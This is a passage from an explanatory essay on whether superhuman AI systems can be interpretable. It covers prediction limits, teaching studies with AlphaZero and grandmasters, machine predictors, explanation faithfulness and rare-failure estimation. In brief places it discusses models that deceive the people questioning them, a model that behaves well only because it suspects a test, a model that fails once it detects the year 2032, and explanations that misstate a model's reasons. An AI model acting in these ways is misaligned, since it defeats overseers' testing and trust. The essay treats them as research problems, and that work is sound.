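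These calculations assume that observers know the system's goal, here a good result for the patient. Bellot and colleagues show that if the system has learned a different goal, and nobody knows how the two are related, observers can't infer anything about its choices in new settings. If they know that the two goals usually agree, they can still infer something. Chess is an unusually favourable case because the rules and what counts as winning are the same in every game.

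A relaxed definition could require only weak predictability, such as being able to rule out some of a system's actions. A poor chess player can be almost sure that a champion won't leave himself open to checkmate on the next move, without being able to play like a champion. Ruling out a single action is a modest achievement, but it is valuable if that action is the dangerous one.

### Knowing what a system will never do

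Some interpretability researchers distinguish predicting a system's behaviour from assuring that it has a property. A prediction might be about whether a robot will smash a particular vase, whereas an assurance covers a whole class of cases, such as that the robot never acts against people's interests. The strongest kind of assurance is a mathematical proof. Weaker kinds include pictures of a network's inner workings, which can also persuade people of things that aren't true.

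A property of a model can be much easier to establish than a single output. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a missed payment could ever help an applicant under the lender's 3,000-feature score. If only one feature depends on missed payments, an auditor can answer this for every applicant in a minute by checking whether that feature's weight is negative. Working out one applicant's score by hand takes over eight hours. Such a property is harder to check in a neural network, where a change to one input passes through many layers and may raise the output in one case and lower it in another.

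Some properties of a system can't be established from its behaviour alone. Bellot and colleagues consider a system fair to someone if, according to its own model of the world, that person would have done equally well had they belonged to a different group. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with perfect fairness in this sense, so observers can never show from behaviour that the system is unfair. They can't show that it is close to fair either.

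Alfonseca and colleagues argued in 2021 that nobody could guarantee the safety of a superintelligent system. Their argument is closely related to Rice's theorem. A program could run a second program and then do something harmful if the second one finishes. Deciding whether the first program is safe means deciding whether the second will ever finish, and no general method can do this for every program.

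*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), notes that engineers can still check particular programs, as with Rice's theorem, such as one that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that the original argument proves too much, since it would also rule out reliable calculators. They add that language models can in principle run any program, so engineers would have to show that a particular system won't run harmful ones. CSER thinks designers could build advanced AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

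Yampolskiy bases his claim that AI can never be 100% safe on his proof that nobody can predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. But he accepts that people can often predict a system's overall behaviour, just as they can predict many physical processes without tracking every atom.

His proof works because someone who knew the system's decisions could make the same ones, but knowing only a property of those decisions isn't enough to reproduce them. Suppose a superhuman system prescribes drugs, and separate software blocks any dose above the legal maximum. If that software works, a pharmacist can be sure that no prescription will exceed the maximum, even if she doesn't know what the system will prescribe. Knowing the limit doesn't enable her to prescribe as well as the system does, so there is no contradiction in the system outperforming her.

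Yampolskiy also argues that there are infinitely many ways to reach any goal and that most of them are unsafe. This is a good reason not to rely only on outcome forecasts, because a friend who gets you to the airport on time may have driven along the pavement. The pharmacist's guarantee isn't enough either, since two permitted doses could be dangerous together. But to show that complete safety is impossible, Yampolskiy would need to argue that no set of properties could be enough, and he doesn't do this in his proof.

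Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to rule out these broader predictions. They argue that no intelligent system can be certain of the result of its deliberation before it deliberates. If a simple method could predict whether the system's behaviour would be safe, the system could apply that method to itself and learn the result in advance. They conclude that no such method can exist.

The argument's first premise is plausible if "the result" means the exact decision, but a safety forecast is much less specific. Someone choosing between pasta and ratatouille for a dinner party may not know which they will pick, but they already know that they won't decide to poison their guests. If that knowledge isn't certain, the argument rules out only forecasts made with certainty, and a definition of interpretability could require only reliable ones.

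## Can people learn from a superhuman system what they could not have predicted?

A system that outperforms people could count as interpretable if the prediction definition were relaxed, or if people learned from the system and improved. Judges who know the bail rule described earlier can decide cases as well as it does, even though none of them had worked it out. In 1988 the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed a set of criteria for machine learning, the strictest of which requires a system to improve people's performance in this way.

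*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) restates the criteria for weak, strong and ultra-strong learners. A system is a weak learner if its predictions improve as it gets more data. It is a strong learner if it also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as a rule or a formula. It is an ultra-strong learner if it also teaches people what it has learned, and they then do better than they would have by studying the same data on their own.

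Suppose the program that produced Dana's loan score gets more accurate as the lender gives it more old loans. It is then a weak learner, and because it produces a readable formula, it is also a strong one. To find out whether it is ultra-strong, the lender could give the formula to one group of new loan officers and the old loan records to another, then see which group was better at judging who would repay:

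teaching gain = score after studying the machine's explanation − score after studying the data alone

This measure is similar to the simulatability gain, but researchers score people on the task itself rather than on predicting the model's output. People only have to improve, not match the system, so a superhuman system can be an ultra-strong learner.

### Grandparents disguised as chemistry

Muggleton and colleagues ran the first human test of Michie's strictest criterion. They used Metagol, a program that learns logical rules from examples, to learn the concept of a grandparent. It produced four short rules, one for each combination of father and mother. Under one of them, X is a grandparent of Y if X is the father of Y's mother. The researchers then disguised the family tree as a made-up branch of chemistry, in which "grandparent" became "exothermic", so that nobody would recognise it.

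The participants were 43 cognitive science undergraduates who had studied logic and programming. Of the 22 who saw only the examples and tried to work out the rules themselves, 13 wrote down an answer and one got it right. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases. After reading Metagol's rules, they averaged 5.24 on an equivalent test. Practice explains little of this improvement, because the remaining 21 participants, who read the rules without first trying to find them, averaged 4.33.

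The size of the gain is a little misleading. Five of the seven questions asked only whether the relation held between two things, so guessing on those alone would have earned a student 2.5 on average. A score of 1.76 suggests that many students didn't answer some of the questions until they had the rules.

The students were also learning something they had known since childhood, so the experiment didn't involve superhuman knowledge. But it showed that a rule can be very hard to find and fairly easy to use. Muggleton and colleagues infer that there is a whole class of such concepts. People may be able to catch up, at least in part, with a superhuman system whose advantage comes from these concepts, but an explanation won't help them much if the advantage comes from fast calculation or millions of memorised facts.

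Explanations can also hinder learning. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, 2020) reports experiments with simple two-player games. People learned better with a machine's explanation than on their own if the explanation fell within a "cognitive window", and significantly worse if it fell outside. Roughly, an explanation falls outside the window when following it takes more effort than solving the problem without it.

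*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) later tested whether language models could write the explanations. Participants had to choose the first test for finding a faulty gate in an electrical circuit. A good test divides the possibly faulty gates evenly. If any of eight gates could be faulty, a test that splits them into two groups of four provides one bit of information, while one that separates a single gate from the other seven provides about 0.54 bits on average. A program similar to Metagol had learned this strategy, and language models turned its rules into plain English.

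The researchers analysed results from 144 people. Some learned by themselves, some read the language models' explanations and some read short ones by experts. The participants then chose tests for circuits, for blocked water pipes and for finding a number in an ordered list. No group did significantly better than the others on any of these. Among the 56 people who had done best on their first question, those with the experts' explanations did better on circuits, but the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

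Language models acting as judges had rated the machine-written explanations above the kind of expert-written ones that taught people successfully in earlier studies. The judges gave higher ratings to detailed explanations, and the experts had kept to the core rule. Finding out whether an explanation teaches people something therefore requires testing people. The models that wrote the explanations, including DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may teach better.

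### Looking for new ideas inside AlphaZero

Experts already knew everything in these lessons. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach new chess ideas to some of the world's best players.

AlphaZero, which combines search with a neural network, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had already found many familiar human concepts inside the network, so Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that were unfamiliar to people.

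Schut and colleagues first looked for signs that such concepts existed. When AlphaZero's network processes a position, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations. They fed in positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games, and counted how many independent patterns of activation each set produced. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 patterns and the human games 7,857. In another, the counts were 6,771 and 6,544. These differences of 3–5% suggest that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games lack, but they don't show what it is or whether it is useful.

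To find individual concepts, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it considered worse. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a set of weights, one for each number in a layer. Multiplying the activations by the weights and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present, just as Dana's three numbers and their weights give her loan score. The weights have to satisfy this condition:

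concept score in the preferred line at move t ≥ concept score in the worse line at move t, for every t

Suppose a layer has only three numbers. In the preferred line they are (2, 0, 1) after the first move and (3, 1, 1) after the second, and in the worse line they are (1, 0, 1) and (1, 2, 1). The weights (1, 0, 0) satisfy the condition because the preferred line has the higher weighted sum after both moves (2 against 1, then 3 against 1). Many other weights would work, so the researchers chose the set with the smallest total size, which makes most of the weights zero. If AlphaZero's plan was to avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

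They did this for positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo scale of chess strength, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the weaker. AlphaZero had presumably learned, near the end of its training, whatever changed its choice of move in those positions.

Most of the resulting sets of weights were useless or described things people already knew, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. The first filter kept only concepts that could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions where the concept applied, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

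The second filter was for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each remaining set of weights from the patterns in human games, and then from those in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns always reproduced it more accurately, which eliminated another 27.1%. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

"Novel" here means unlike the patterns that human games produce in AlphaZero's network, so a grandmaster might already know a novel idea but never have had a reason to play it. Schut and colleagues accept that a new concept may be closely related to old ones, and may be novel in how it combines them on the board.

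### Four champions, 103 puzzles

The surviving concepts had no names or descriptions, so the researchers taught them through puzzles, a common method in chess coaching. Each puzzle was a position where the concept applied, and the solution was AlphaZero's move.

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each received a different set of three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept. They tried to solve the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's lines for the same positions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept.

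| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues), gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which would be 7 of 16 puzzles. The published version gives it as 7 of 15 but still reports a gain of six percentage points, which matches the preprint's score. The one-puzzle difference does not affect the conclusion.

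In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, where a black pawn could chase it away by advancing to h6, and then went back to e3. The extra move is useful because the pawn's advance weakens the position of Black's king. A few moves later, White can therefore give up the queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a bishop and a knight, together worth 6. According to Schut and colleagues, White stands better with the black pawn on h6 and would be losing if the pawn were not there.

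The player who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two afterwards. The researchers admit that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles have in common. They describe the concept as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own pieces, which could describe much of good chess. So the player may have learned something from AlphaZero that nobody can yet put into words. That would be hard to reconcile with Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition, which requires someone to explain or present the system in understandable terms.

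Schut and colleagues call the human study preliminary and a proof of concept. That seems right, because the improvement could have several other explanations. The puzzles before and after were different, and one set may have been easier, even though the researchers assigned them at random. The players may also have learned only to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with champions, who look for unusual ideas all the time.

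A control group would have helped settle this. When the researchers taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared lessons on one concept with lessons on random positions. They didn't do this with people, so nobody knows whether the grandmasters would have improved as much by spending the same time on AlphaZero's other good moves. For the same reason, the study doesn't quite meet Michie's criterion, which requires a comparison with people who learn without the machine's explanation.

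The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper reports that the standard error of this average, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is 0.12. But because the number of puzzles solved can change only by whole numbers, these results require a standard error across concepts of at least 0.3. The gain could still be statistically significant, but by a much smaller margin. If the score on each of the ten concepts that showed a change had been equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least this uneven would happen about 11% of the time.

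Even if the players did improve, they still missed 27 of the 51 final puzzles. The correct answer was whatever AlphaZero would play, so the study was a forward simulation test on a superhuman system, with probably the most expert participants ever recruited for one. By the prediction definition, AlphaZero remained hard to interpret in these positions. The positions were unusually difficult, though, and the players would presumably agree with AlphaZero much more often in ordinary games.

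The exclusion argument allows for this result because the best human score can rise. Here it may have risen from 25% to 47% after a short course of study. Nobody tested whether the players won more games afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that the players might have learned more with unlimited time or a chance to try their own moves against AlphaZero's replies.

Michie's criterion has a different weakness as a definition of interpretability, which is that people can improve after hearing a false explanation. Suppose a chess program told its users that it always looks at the far side of the board before attacking. Users who adopted this habit might play better even if the program does nothing of the kind. Improvement alone shows that an explanation is useful, but not whether it is faithful to the system. Metagol's students avoided this problem because the rules they read *were* the model.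 The grandmasters avoided part of it because the researchers scored them on agreement with AlphaZero.

### The model as tutor

Unlike AlphaZero, language models can answer questions about what they do. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should help to teach people about itself. They call a method agentic if the model takes the initiative over several turns of conversation, keeps track of what the person knows, and uses this to help the person understand the model better.

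Kim and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a chess player talks to a version of AlphaZero built on a language model. The program infers that the player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvring, and sets puzzles that are slightly too hard to solve without help. The conversation might also need new vocabulary. Kim and colleagues point to a method that adds an invented word, such as "super_chess_37", to a language model's vocabulary to stand for one of the model's own concepts. A person can then ask about the concept without first finding an English translation.

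To check whether the lesson worked, they suggest asking the person to predict the concept in new cases and comparing the predictions with the model's answers. The person might predict whether the model would refuse a request, whether it would rate an answer as good, or whether super_chess_37 applies to a position. If the researchers can't get the model's answers, they can measure a practical result instead, such as whether the player's Elo rating goes up.

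This brings prediction back in, but usually in a form that the exclusion argument doesn't apply to. Knowing that a concept applies to a position doesn't tell a player which move to make, so someone could recognise super_chess_37 every time and still lose to the program. But Kim and colleagues also allow the concept to be the model's superhuman move itself, and anyone who could consistently predict that move could play as well as the model.

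The proposal depends on the model cooperating. Kim and colleagues accept that it may not be the right tool for a model that tries to deceive people, and when the stakes are high they recommend methods that inspect the inside of the model. They also suggest questioning a model while altering its internal parts, which might make it harder for the model to keep a false story consistent. Even an honest model may not know why it behaves as it does, just as native speakers may struggle to explain the grammar of their language.

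Testing also takes a lot of work, because every conversation is different and every student starts with different knowledge. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest using language models as stand-in students while researchers develop a method, although the eventual goal is to teach real people. The circuit study is a reason for caution, because its language-model judges preferred explanations that taught people nothing measurable, though judging an explanation is a different task from simulating a student.

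### Proofs that nobody could have written

A person can sometimes understand an answer that they could not have produced. Few people can work out in their heads which two whole numbers, both greater than 1, multiply to make 8,633, but anyone who can multiply on paper can check that 89 × 97 = 8,633.

Mathematicians can similarly check a proof that none of them could have written or foreseen, because each step has to follow from earlier ones. A chess move is harder to check because, unlike a proof, it doesn't come with the whole argument. Someone who doubts AlphaZero's queen sacrifice has to work through Black's possible replies themselves.

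Computers can check proofs too, if someone writes them in a formal language such as Lean. The software confirms that every step obeys the rules of logic. People still need to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant, but they don't have to follow the argument.

If an AI system proves a conjecture and Lean accepts the proof, anyone who trusts Lean and the formal statement of the conjecture can be certain of the result without understanding any of the proof.

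Mathematicians who do study such a proof can learn why the conjecture is true. They don't learn from it why the model tried that approach or what it will try next. Understanding the model was also different from understanding the world in the pneumonia case, but there the model was easier to understand. Caruana and colleagues could read it but had to guess about the patients.

If an answer comes with a proof that people can check, they can know it is right without understanding the system that produced it. But most of what people want from AI systems doesn't come with a proof. For example, no formal argument shows that a patient needs surgery or that a borrower will repay a loan.

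People may also want more than to know that an answer is right. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks. In their declaration, which Tao (2026) published in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that language models can now solve major open problems. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that the declaration appeared a week after AI had solved one of the biggest.

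According to a Chinese news report, 第一财经's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联合警告* (2026), the medallists regard solving a problem as a tool for reaching understanding and a proxy for having reached it. The proxy worked in the past because solving a famous problem usually required a new idea. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the idea, sometimes for decades, until students could learn it. If companies produce verdicts of true or false faster than anyone can absorb them, the number of solved problems stops measuring how much people understand. The medallists add that companies have announced some solutions too hastily for anyone to write them up properly, extract the new methods or credit earlier work.

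Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that standards of understanding have changed before. For example, the proof that classifies the finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, and no individual can fully absorb it. He expects it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces, and doesn't think this is necessarily a defect.

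If Nguyen is right, the usual definitions of interpretability are too narrow. Molnar's refers to "a human" and Miller's to "an observer", but a group might understand a system that none of its members could understand alone. Understanding a proof is harder to divide among people than checking it, because each person can verify their own pages, but somebody has to know how the pages fit together. The medallists' complaint is also partly about speed, since a group that needs ten years to understand a proof will fall behind if a new one arrives every month.

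Researchers could use Michie's criterion to test whether mathematicians have understood a proof or only checked it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that AI systems that do science should communicate their discoveries in forms that improve people's later scientific work, and that researchers can measure whether that work improves. For a proof, they could have one group of mathematicians study it for a month while another group studied only the earlier literature, then give both groups a related unsolved problem where merely memorising the proof would give no advantage.

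## May another machine do the predicting?

Asking several mathematicians to spend a month on a proof to test whether they understood it would be slow and expensive. Even simple prediction tests are hard to run on many people. Hong and Roth's study of GPT-4's explanations, for instance, had 28 student volunteers. Many researchers now give prediction tests to a language model instead. The model reads an explanation of another system and predicts what that system will do, and researchers score its predictions as they would a person's.

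Using a machine as the predictor allows much larger studies. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of questions. Five models, most of them also among the 18, predicted the answers with and without explanations, making 1.26 million predictions in total. At 30 seconds per prediction, one person would need about five years of full-time work to make that many.

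If the definition allowed a machine to do the predicting, systems that outperform everyone could also count as interpretable. Nobody who plays worse than AlphaZero can consistently predict its moves under the same conditions, but another program of the same strength might.

### Interpretable to whom?

Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, define interpretability as a relation between two systems, A and B. Either could be a person or a program. The simplest version of their definition looks only at outputs. B is interpretable by A on a given input if A can also process that input and

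distance between A's output and B's output < δ

where δ is a small number that sets how much disagreement to allow. A doesn't have to predict anything, only to give nearly the same answer itself. For people, this is even stricter than the prediction definition. If a system diagnoses a patient correctly and a doctor gets it wrong, the system isn't interpretable by that doctor for that patient, even if she knew what it would say.

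Another version compares the steps that lead to the output. B is interpretable by A if every observed step of B matches a step of A, in the same order. Suppose one program multiplies 12 by 15 by computing 120, then 60, then their sum, 180, while a shorter program shows only 120 and 180. The shorter program is interpretable by the longer one, because both of its steps appear there. The longer program isn't interpretable by the shorter one, which has no step matching the 60. A complex system can therefore interpret a simple one that can't interpret it, and the same would presumably be true of a superhuman system and people.

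Pan and Zhang measure the degree of interpretability as the share of inputs on which the two systems match. If the systems match on 90 of 100 pictures, the degree is 0.9.

Pan and Zhang wanted to put a person in the place of A, but nobody can write down all the steps by which people recognise things. Someone might see a handwritten 4 as an angle crossed by a vertical stroke, as a vertical stroke joined to a plus sign, or simply as a 4. So when Pan and Zhang trained their own networks, they showed a user what each unit responded to and asked whether it meant anything. This method is sensible, but it again relies on a person's judgement, and it tests something closer to Lipton's decomposability than to agreement between two systems.

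### What the predictors gained

In 2023, OpenAI used a machine predictor to score explanations of single neurons, the small units that make up a network. GPT-4 wrote a short description of what a neuron in GPT-2, an older model, responded to. GPT-4 then used only the description to guess how strongly the neuron would respond to each token of a text. The closer the guesses were to the real responses, the higher the description scored.

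Mayne and colleagues instead tested predictions of a model's whole answers, using seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. For example, a model might decide whether a man in his forties with a certain kind of chest pain has heart disease, and explain why. A predictor then had to say what the model would decide about another patient whose record differed in at most two features.

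The explanations of all 18 models helped, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. A predictor that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points, so Mayne and colleagues also calculated how much of the possible improvement each model's explanations delivered:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 points of error, so the normalised gain is 30%. The 18 models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%.

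The average normalised gain was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset but only 6.0% on moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would drive straight on again. Depending on the model, roughly 5–15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

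Mayne and colleagues also tested whether a model's own explanation was better than another model's. They replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. For OpenAI's GPT-5 models, the normalised gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, and in the other four families it fell by 1.7 to 3.0 points. They take this as evidence that a model's explanations contain information about itself that other models lack. But the replacement explanations still provided 88–95% of the gain, although they were matched to the original model only by its answer. A high gain is therefore weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, since any sensible reason for the answer does nearly as well.

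### Two misleading names

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) chose behaviour that was harder to explain. They had a language model search other models' responses for anything unexpected, then edit the prompts to find out what had caused it.

In 26 of 30 responses, Google's Gemma 3 gave the range of numbers returned by the function call randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when it is actually 2 to 11. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min", which suggested a range. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses.

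The researchers turned these experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change the behaviour. Five predictors answered them, first from the transcript alone and then with the model's explanation of its behaviour. Explanations from two untrained models, one small and one large, did not improve their answers.

Karvonen and colleagues then trained both models on tens of thousands of explanations drawn from such experiments. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate. Training had led the models to produce confident claims about which edits would change their behaviour, and these claims were often wrong. Strong predictors could already answer many of the questions correctly from the transcript, so a bad explanation was more likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

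Three tools that describe a model's activations didn't help predictors either. The tools usually picked up both the feature an edit changed and the behaviour in question, but rarely connected the two. One tool, which describes activations in sentences, explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

### Reasoning, sentences and single words

The form of an explanation also affects how much it helps the predictor. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared six forms using 1,204 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair were about the same Wikipedia passage, and three small models answered them. GPT-5-mini then predicted a model's answer to one question from its answer to the other, with and without an explanation. The table shows how much each form raised the share of predictions that matched the model's answer exactly.

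| Explanation of the model's first answer | Gain in percentage points, lowest to highest of three models |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before it answered | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The sentence in the passage that most influenced the answer | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Influential sentence and words together | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| The model's reason, given after it answered | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential evidence, reworded by another model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
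| Influential words alone | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Step-by-step reasoning may have done best partly because it contains a lot of information about the passage. One follow-up question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. GPT-5-mini first predicted that the model would answer 1890. After reading the model's reasoning, which included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. That fact would help anyone answer the question, whichever model they were trying to predict.

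Hong and Roth checked this by using one model's reasoning to predict another model's answers. Reasoning from Meta's Llama 3 raised the accuracy of predictions by 24.0 points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for the other two models' answers. So about three-quarters of the gain didn't depend on learning anything specific to Llama.

The three studies' results differed so much largely because their prediction tasks differed. In Mayne and colleagues' study, each patient was described by a short list of labelled features, and only one or two of them changed, so an explanation that mentioned cholesterol had a good chance of being relevant. Karvonen and colleagues' transcripts were often long and messy, so even a correct explanation might not mention the edit that a predictor had to judge. Their pipeline also selected behaviour for being unexpected, so the ordinary reasons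 a model readily gives were less likely to be right. Hong and Roth's questions shared a passage, so an explanation of one answer could reveal the next.

Karvonen and colleagues found that the strength of the predictor matters too. The gain from an explanation therefore also depends on the set of questions and the reader. Hong and Roth leave open how closely a machine's gain matches what a person would learn from the same explanation.

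Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, doubt that changing a model's input is a reliable way to test its explanations. A language model may answer the same question differently when asked twice, and removing a comma can change its answer. A wrong prediction of the model's answer might therefore come from the model's instability rather than a bad explanation.

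Mayne and colleagues measured part of this problem by asking two models the same questions repeatedly. A predictor that always knew a model's most likely answer would have achieved a normalised gain of 77.8% for one model and 91.0% for the other. The actual gains were about 35%. Randomness therefore explains roughly a third of the shortfall from 100% for the first model and a seventh for the second. Repeating identical questions doesn't measure the effect of a missing comma, which could change a model's most likely answer.

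### A copy predicts perfectly

Suppose the lender installs its 3,000-feature score on a second computer and calls that computer a predictor. It will predict every decision correctly, and it satisfies Pan and Zhang's definitions because its steps match the original's exactly on every input. By their standard, any model that always gives the same output for the same input is perfectly interpretable to its own copy, even though making a copy doesn't explain anything.

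Karvonen and colleagues faced a practical version of this problem. A predictor that could edit the prompt and run the model would carry out the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict, so they let predictors read the model's activations but not change anything.

Measuring the gain from an explanation gives no credit to a copy of the model used as the predictor, but the copy can still be used as the explanation. As a predictor, the copy is already 100% accurate without an explanation, so its gain is zero. (Its normalised gain is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.) But suppose the lender gives a weak predictor a file containing all 3,000 weights and instructions for adding them up. If the predictor can follow the instructions, its accuracy rises to 100%. A similar file for a language model with 7 billion parameters would count as a perfect explanation, even though nobody understands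 the model.

A definition that allows machine predictors therefore has to limit their resources and the length of the explanation. Researchers could require the predictor to be much smaller than the model, to take no more than a page of explanation as input, and to run faster than the model. If it still predicted well, the page would have to describe a real regularity in the model's behaviour, as the two-fact bail rule does for decisions about release.

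It is hard to say how capable the predictor should be. A predictor that is no better at the task than people, even after reading the explanation, is subject to the same arithmetic that limits them. But one that is much more capable than people may succeed with an explanation that no person could follow.

Pan and Zhang's approach at least requires people to say who or what the model is interpretable to. Researchers could test the claim that a model is "interpretable to Claude Opus 4.8, given one page and one minute," but that claim wouldn't reassure a patient who wanted to know whether her doctor understood the system.

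### A doctor with two black boxes

Suppose a hospital has a diagnostic system that outperforms its doctors, and a separate model that reliably predicts the system's diagnosis for any patient. The doctors don't understand how either one works. A doctor can use the predictor to find out what the system would have diagnosed if a patient were ten years younger. She is only relaying the predictor's answer, like a scientist consulting the all-knowing oracle that Krenn and colleagues imagined, although she seems to pass Woodward's what-if test. If the predictor broke down, she would know no more about the system than she did before she had it.

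The best reply is that people often learn from instruments they don't understand. A doctor can find a tumour on a scan without knowing how the scanner works. If she asked the predictor 200 what-if questions about a diagnostic system, she might notice that age affects the system's diagnosis only when the patient has a fever. She could then use that knowledge without the predictor. The hospital could check this by taking the predictor away and asking her what the system would diagnose for new patients.

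This reply seems right, but it makes the predictor a teaching aid. The doctor's performance without it shows that she has understood something, so the hospital is testing a person again. She could also have put her 200 questions to the diagnostic system itself. Karvonen and colleagues likewise say that doing well on their own test is not useful in itself, because anyone with access to the model could run the experiment.

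A separate predictor is more useful when nobody can run the experiment. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a model that behaves well because it suspects someone is testing it, but doesn't say so. No simple edit to the prompt would show whether this suspicion caused the good behavior. People would have to trust the predictor based on its accuracy on questions they could check.

### Failures too rare to see

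Some failures are so rare that testers may never see one. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Hilton works, wants to estimate the probability of such failures from the model's structure. ARC proposes to judge an explanation by how well it supports such estimates, whether or not anyone can read it.

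The usual way to estimate a model's average behaviour is sampling, which means running it on random inputs and averaging the results. Telling an average of 49% from one of 50% takes about 10,000 samples. To detect something that happens once in 10^18 inputs, testers would need about 10^18 samples.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a case where knowing a model's structure helps. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, and an analysis of the model shows that they are independent. If each holds for one input in a million, all three hold for one in 10^18. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes only about 3 million samples.

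A person can follow that explanation, but ARC expects the structure of most networks to be far too complex for anyone to understand fully. It imagines explanations in a formal language that "may be as incomprehensible to a human as the neural net". An algorithm would read the explanation and calculate the estimate. ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the network itself, that lets such an algorithm do at least as well as sampling:

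average squared error of the estimate ≤ variance of the network's output ÷ number of samples that take the same time

ARC calls this the matching sampling principle. ARC aims only to match sampling in the worst case, but expects to do much better on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit.

A copy of the network has no advantage here, because running it on random inputs is just sampling. ARC also requires the algorithm to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it never assumes the network behaves the same way on untested inputs as on tested ones. Suppose the known structure suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic algorithm would use 1 for those 100 inputs and still assume an average of 0 for all the others, unless the explanation gave a reason to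 expect something else.

An explanation could also just state the answer. ARC therefore requires the algorithm to estimate the network's average output in many randomly chosen contexts, so that writing down a single number isn't enough.

This standard doesn't exclude superhuman systems, since people can know how often a system fails without being able to do its job. But the standard depends on the word "mechanistic", which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hasn't formally defined. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* also reports that researchers can't yet describe every type of structure a network might learn, or say how an algorithm should use each one.

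The clearest success so far is on untrained networks, whose weights are random. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that its best algorithms beat sampling on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. In some cases they matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the computation. The method starts from simple statistical assumptions about the activations, and training can make those assumptions badly wrong.

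### Second-largest numbers

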